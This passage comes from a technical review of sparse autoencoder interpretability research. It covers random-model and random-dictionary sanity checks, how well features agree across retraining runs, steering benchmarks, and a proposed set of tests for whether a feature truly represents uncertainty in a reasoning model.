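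It may seem odd that a random network has features at all. One possible reason is that the structure comes from the text. Suppose a vector x is a sum of a few token-related directions, written x = Dz, where z is a list with few non-zero entries. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same sparse list z still describes the result, and a dictionary can recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

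Some labels from random models sound abstract. One feature in a random version of the largest model is most active on the token "Stark", as in the Starkville symphony orchestra, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Its label describes nouns for individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Another feature, in the model before training, is almost equally active on tennis trainers, training simulators and Asics trainers, which are shoes. It tracks a word without separating its senses, whereas BERT's feature for "left" had learned to separate them by layer 4.

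To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in its top-activating examples. H is 0 if all the activation falls on a single token and about 2.1 if it is split equally among eight. The average H rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was usually lower in the random models, whose features did not become more complex with depth.

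A high H does not make a feature abstract. The features in the case with random inputs had consistently high values because they followed no pattern, and their labels were poor. The trained models differed in having some features that were spread over many tokens and still had good labels. Even so, this combination is weak evidence for a reasoning feature, since a feature that responds equally to ten hedging words would have an H of 2.3. The control shows that a high label score alone does not establish that a feature is a learned concept. As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the labels from trained models are wrong.

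### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized the dictionary. Several of them had also worked on the search for features of uncertainty and reflection. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and restricted some of them in one of three ways:

- Frozen directions: the features keep random directions, and only the encoder learns.
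- Nearly frozen directions: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point has to stay at or above 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: random encoder weights fix the pattern of inputs to which each feature responds, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.

The table gives their reported results. The label score is a detection accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5. Concept detection uses the single best feature for each concept, such as the sentiment of a review. For causal editing, the researchers transfer some of the feature activations for "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French, and the score averages success on the two. The first row is for JumpReLU autoencoders and the others are for BatchTopK.

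| Test | Fully trained | Nearly frozen directions | Frozen directions | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average label score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Concept detection | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot certify that a dictionary has found meaningful features. Their case is strong for concept detection, because completely random directions did as well as learned ones. A dictionary has so many features that some will correlate with almost any concept.

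For labels and editing, the near-match depends on the second kind of dictionary, which is less random than its name suggests. The vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a useful direction stays within the limit, and its similarity to the useful direction is about 0.6. These dictionaries could therefore learn a lot. When the researchers froze the encoder completely, only about 30% of the features had a label score above 0.7. The strict controls separate learned dictionaries from random ones on some tests, though by less than one might expect.

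They also found that a dictionary can reconstruct vectors well without having found the right directions. They built artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200, while a TopK dictionary found nearly all of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of dictionary explained about 71%. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. The right directions may be easier or harder to find in real networks, since the artificial concepts occurred independently.

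### Training the dictionary again

If a feature stands for something in the model, we might expect another dictionary trained on the same model to contain it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training dictionaries on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changing only the random numbers with which training starts.

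An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. It ran once on the encoder weights and once on the directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the features were shared between two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M, and 30% between two of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

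Shared features had better labels on average, but a feature with a good label was not always shared. One feature in the first dictionary for Pythia responds to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91. Its partner in the second dictionary responds to punctuation and short connecting words, and its label scored 0.46. The two features had a similarity of only 0.27.

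The legal feature isn't necessarily an artifact. A dictionary has limited room, so each run may capture different concepts from the model. Two runs could also divide the same region of the space in different ways, and Paulo and Belrose favour a view of this kind. They describe a dictionary as a useful way to break up the model's activity and doubt that it lists the features the model truly uses. The overlap between runs also depends on choices that have little to do with the model. It fell when they added features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than the TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller L1 dictionaries had found that over 90% of features were shared.

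Finding the same feature in every training run doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. The runs share the same text and training objective, so anything the objective encourages, such as absorption, could appear each time. A better test is whether every new dictionary contains a feature, or small group of features, that passes the same behavioural tests, even if the directions differ.

### Comparison with simpler methods

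*AxBench*, the benchmark on which simple baselines steered better than sparse autoencoders, also bears on labels, since it tests whether a feature can produce the concept that its label names. A steered model answers ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for following the instruction, for including the concept and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/instruction + 1/concept + 1/fluency)

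Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A single 0 makes the score 0, so pushing a feature until the model writes about nothing else scores 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best method.

A low score on this test could mean that the feature steers the model poorly or that its label is wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to separate these explanations. *AxBench* had used labels written by language models and published on Neuronpedia, a public website of features. Jørgensen and Hansen started instead from known concepts, using the tags, such as "baseball", that users add to posts on the question site Stack Exchange. For each tag, they looked for the feature whose activity best predicted it. They then discarded tag-feature pairs whose feature had little influence on relevant output words and kept the best 50. They also chose a steering strength for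 each feature separately, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all features.

With these changes, steering with features came close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. The result makes it likely that poor labels and poor selection caused much of the earlier failure. It is weaker evidence about the average labelled feature, because these were the best matches from a whole dictionary. The tags are also mostly topics, and it is easier to find a feature that makes a model mention baseball than one that makes it reason by elimination.

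Prompting is an odd baseline for testing what a feature represents. The model is trained to follow instructions, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, so a request to write about baseball will succeed whether the model represents baseball with one direction or a thousand.

The usual alternative for detecting a known concept is a linear probe trained on examples. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, among their evidence that dictionaries generalize poorly from task to task. They also cite the negative results that Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 as a case where dictionaries disappointed in practical use.

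Comparisons of this kind depend on the test texts. *AxBench* uses a language model to write texts that incorporate a concept, and instructs it to avoid copying words from the concept's definition if possible. This makes it harder to succeed by matching vocabulary. But the instruction also allows texts that are not fully coherent, so a concept may appear where it adds nothing to the meaning of the text.

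One reply to the negative results is that they test dictionaries on the wrong task. Training a probe requires examples of the concept, so someone must already have thought of it. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders should be used to discover unknown concepts. The inner-conflict feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a good example of this use. Once researchers have found a concept this way, they can write examples and train a probe. Even if the probe works better than the feature, the idea came from the dictionary.

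That is a good argument that the method is useful, but a label is still weak evidence that the model uses the concept. If anything, a discovered concept needs more testing than a known one, because at first the only evidence for it is the examples that produced the label.

A probe can help test a feature's label. If a probe for deception detects it in texts where the feature labelled "deception" is inactive, the model contains information about deception that the feature misses, and the label is too broad. If the probe and the feature detect deception equally well, the information is present in the model, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

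### Effects that change with the context

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by removing the feature and seeing what changes. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each feature in many contexts and checked whether the effect was the same every time. They used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and three types of dictionary, each with about 65,000 features.

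In each context they reconstructed the activation vector once with the feature and once without it, and ran both versions through the rest of the model. The difference between the two sets of token scores is a vector Δ, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. Their main measure of consistency is

C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all pairs of contexts i and j

If removing a feature always lowers the score of "Paris" and changes nothing else, all the effect vectors point the same way and C is 1. If removing it lowers only the score of "apple" in one context and only the score of "car" in another, the cosine similarity between the two effects is 0.

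Hoang and colleagues wanted to compare features that carry a piece of information with features that help carry out an operation. For operations, they used four tasks that depend on the prompt. The model had to copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, give the label that belongs to certain trigger words, apply a rule about invented categories ("Every storpist is a stopin"), or translate a word. They picked the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task, which gave 239 features across all tasks and dictionaries, with some counted more than once.

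These features clearly matter as groups. In the trigger-word task, the TopK dictionary had nine of them, and removing all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features of similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Yet only three of the 239 features had one consistent direction of effect. Another three had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns in the analysis.

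The information features tested were those that help to edit a city's country. Only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had one consistent direction. About 19% had effects with some low-dimensional structure, so these features were more orderly than the ones for operations.

Hoang and colleagues did not label the features or score any labels, so this result does not show that 236 labels are wrong. A feature for copying ought to support "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and "car" when it is "car", so its effects should point in different directions. The effects of a flexible concept such as "France" should also vary, and in Claude they depended on the question. A label has to predict the feature's effect in each context, so checking whether the effect is constant is a good test only when the label implies that it should be.

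That makes the measure useful when a feature's label could name either a word or a concept. A feature that only promotes "wait" should have nearly the same effect in every context, while one that helps check a result might promote "wait" in one context, repeating a calculation in another and substituting numbers in a third.

Hoang and colleagues review more direct mismatches that other researchers have found. Durmus and colleagues found that steering with a feature can change a model's behaviour in ways not expected from the texts that activate it. Arad and colleagues distinguish features that mainly capture patterns in the input from those with an understandable effect on the output.

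### Why steering alone cannot settle the matter

A label can be wrong even when steering produces exactly what it predicts. The mechanism that Ma and colleagues proposed for "wait" is an example. Suppose a feature only raises the score of "wait" at the start of a sentence, and the model normally opens 2% of its sentences with that word. Steering raises the word's score by 2, which multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, and the share rises to 13%. In a solution of 100 sentences, "wait" now appears about 13 times instead of twice. If the model usually follows the word with a 60-token check, the solution grows by about 660 tokens. The model would seem to doubt itself more, even though the feature doesn't represent doubt.

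Researchers could test whether a feature represents doubt or just the word "wait" by steering it while holding the written text fixed, so that no new "wait" can appear. They would then measure whether the model becomes less confident in a result it has already written. They could also insert "wait" without steering, as often as the steered model wrote it. If the model's checks and corrections match those under steering, the word is enough to explain them.

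Strong steering with a feature should be compared with steering along a random vector of the same length. Removing the feature avoids the need for strong steering, but it can miss the feature's role if another feature supplies the same information.

### What it would take for one feature

Galichin and colleagues labelled feature 61104 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B "uncertainty", but the effects of steering it did not clearly fit that label. The feature is therefore a good candidate for a full set of tests, which other researchers could run because the model and the dictionary are both open.

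Researchers testing whether a feature represents uncertainty would first need a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on words. One way is to stop the model at the end of a sentence and have it finish the solution 20 times. Uncertainty about the outcome is fairly low if 19 of the 20 answers agree, and higher if they are split among five. This measures uncertainty about the final answer, which may differ from uncertainty about the latest step, but it can identify uncertain moments in text that contains no "perhaps" or "hmm".

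| Test | Result that would support "uncertainty" | Result that would suggest something else |
|---|---|---|
| Compare uncertain and confident moments, both without hedging words | Much more active at the uncertain moments | No difference: the feature needs the words |
| Use hedging words where nothing is in doubt, as in "Perhaps you could close the door" | Inactive | Active: the feature tracks the words |
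| Repeat the search on a model with random weights and on a dictionary with a frozen encoder | The best features found there do clearly worse | They do as well: the tests are too easy |
| Retrain the dictionary from several random starts | Each one has a feature or small group that passes the first two tests | Most have none: the result depends on one run |
| Train a probe on the same moments | The feature comes close to the probe | The probe does far better: the feature covers only part of the concept |
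| Remove the feature while the text stays fixed | Checks of every kind become less likely, mainly at uncertain moments | Only "wait" and similar words become less likely |
| Steer within the normal range, with hedging words blocked | The model still checks more, and a random direction has no such effect | The extra checks disappear |

The researchers should choose the moments and thresholds before they look at the feature's activity, and set some problems aside for the final test. Otherwise they could adjust the definition of uncertainty until it fits the feature.

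The first five tests examine what the feature represents, and the last two examine whether the model uses it. If feature 61104 passed the first five but removing it changed nothing, the label "uncertainty" would be justified as a description of what the feature tracks, but it would still be unclear whether the model relies on it. The next step would be to remove it together with other features that respond at the same moments, in case they serve the same function. If it failed the first two tests but removing it still made the model write fewer checks, the feature would matter for reasoning but need a more modest label, such as "expressions of hesitation".
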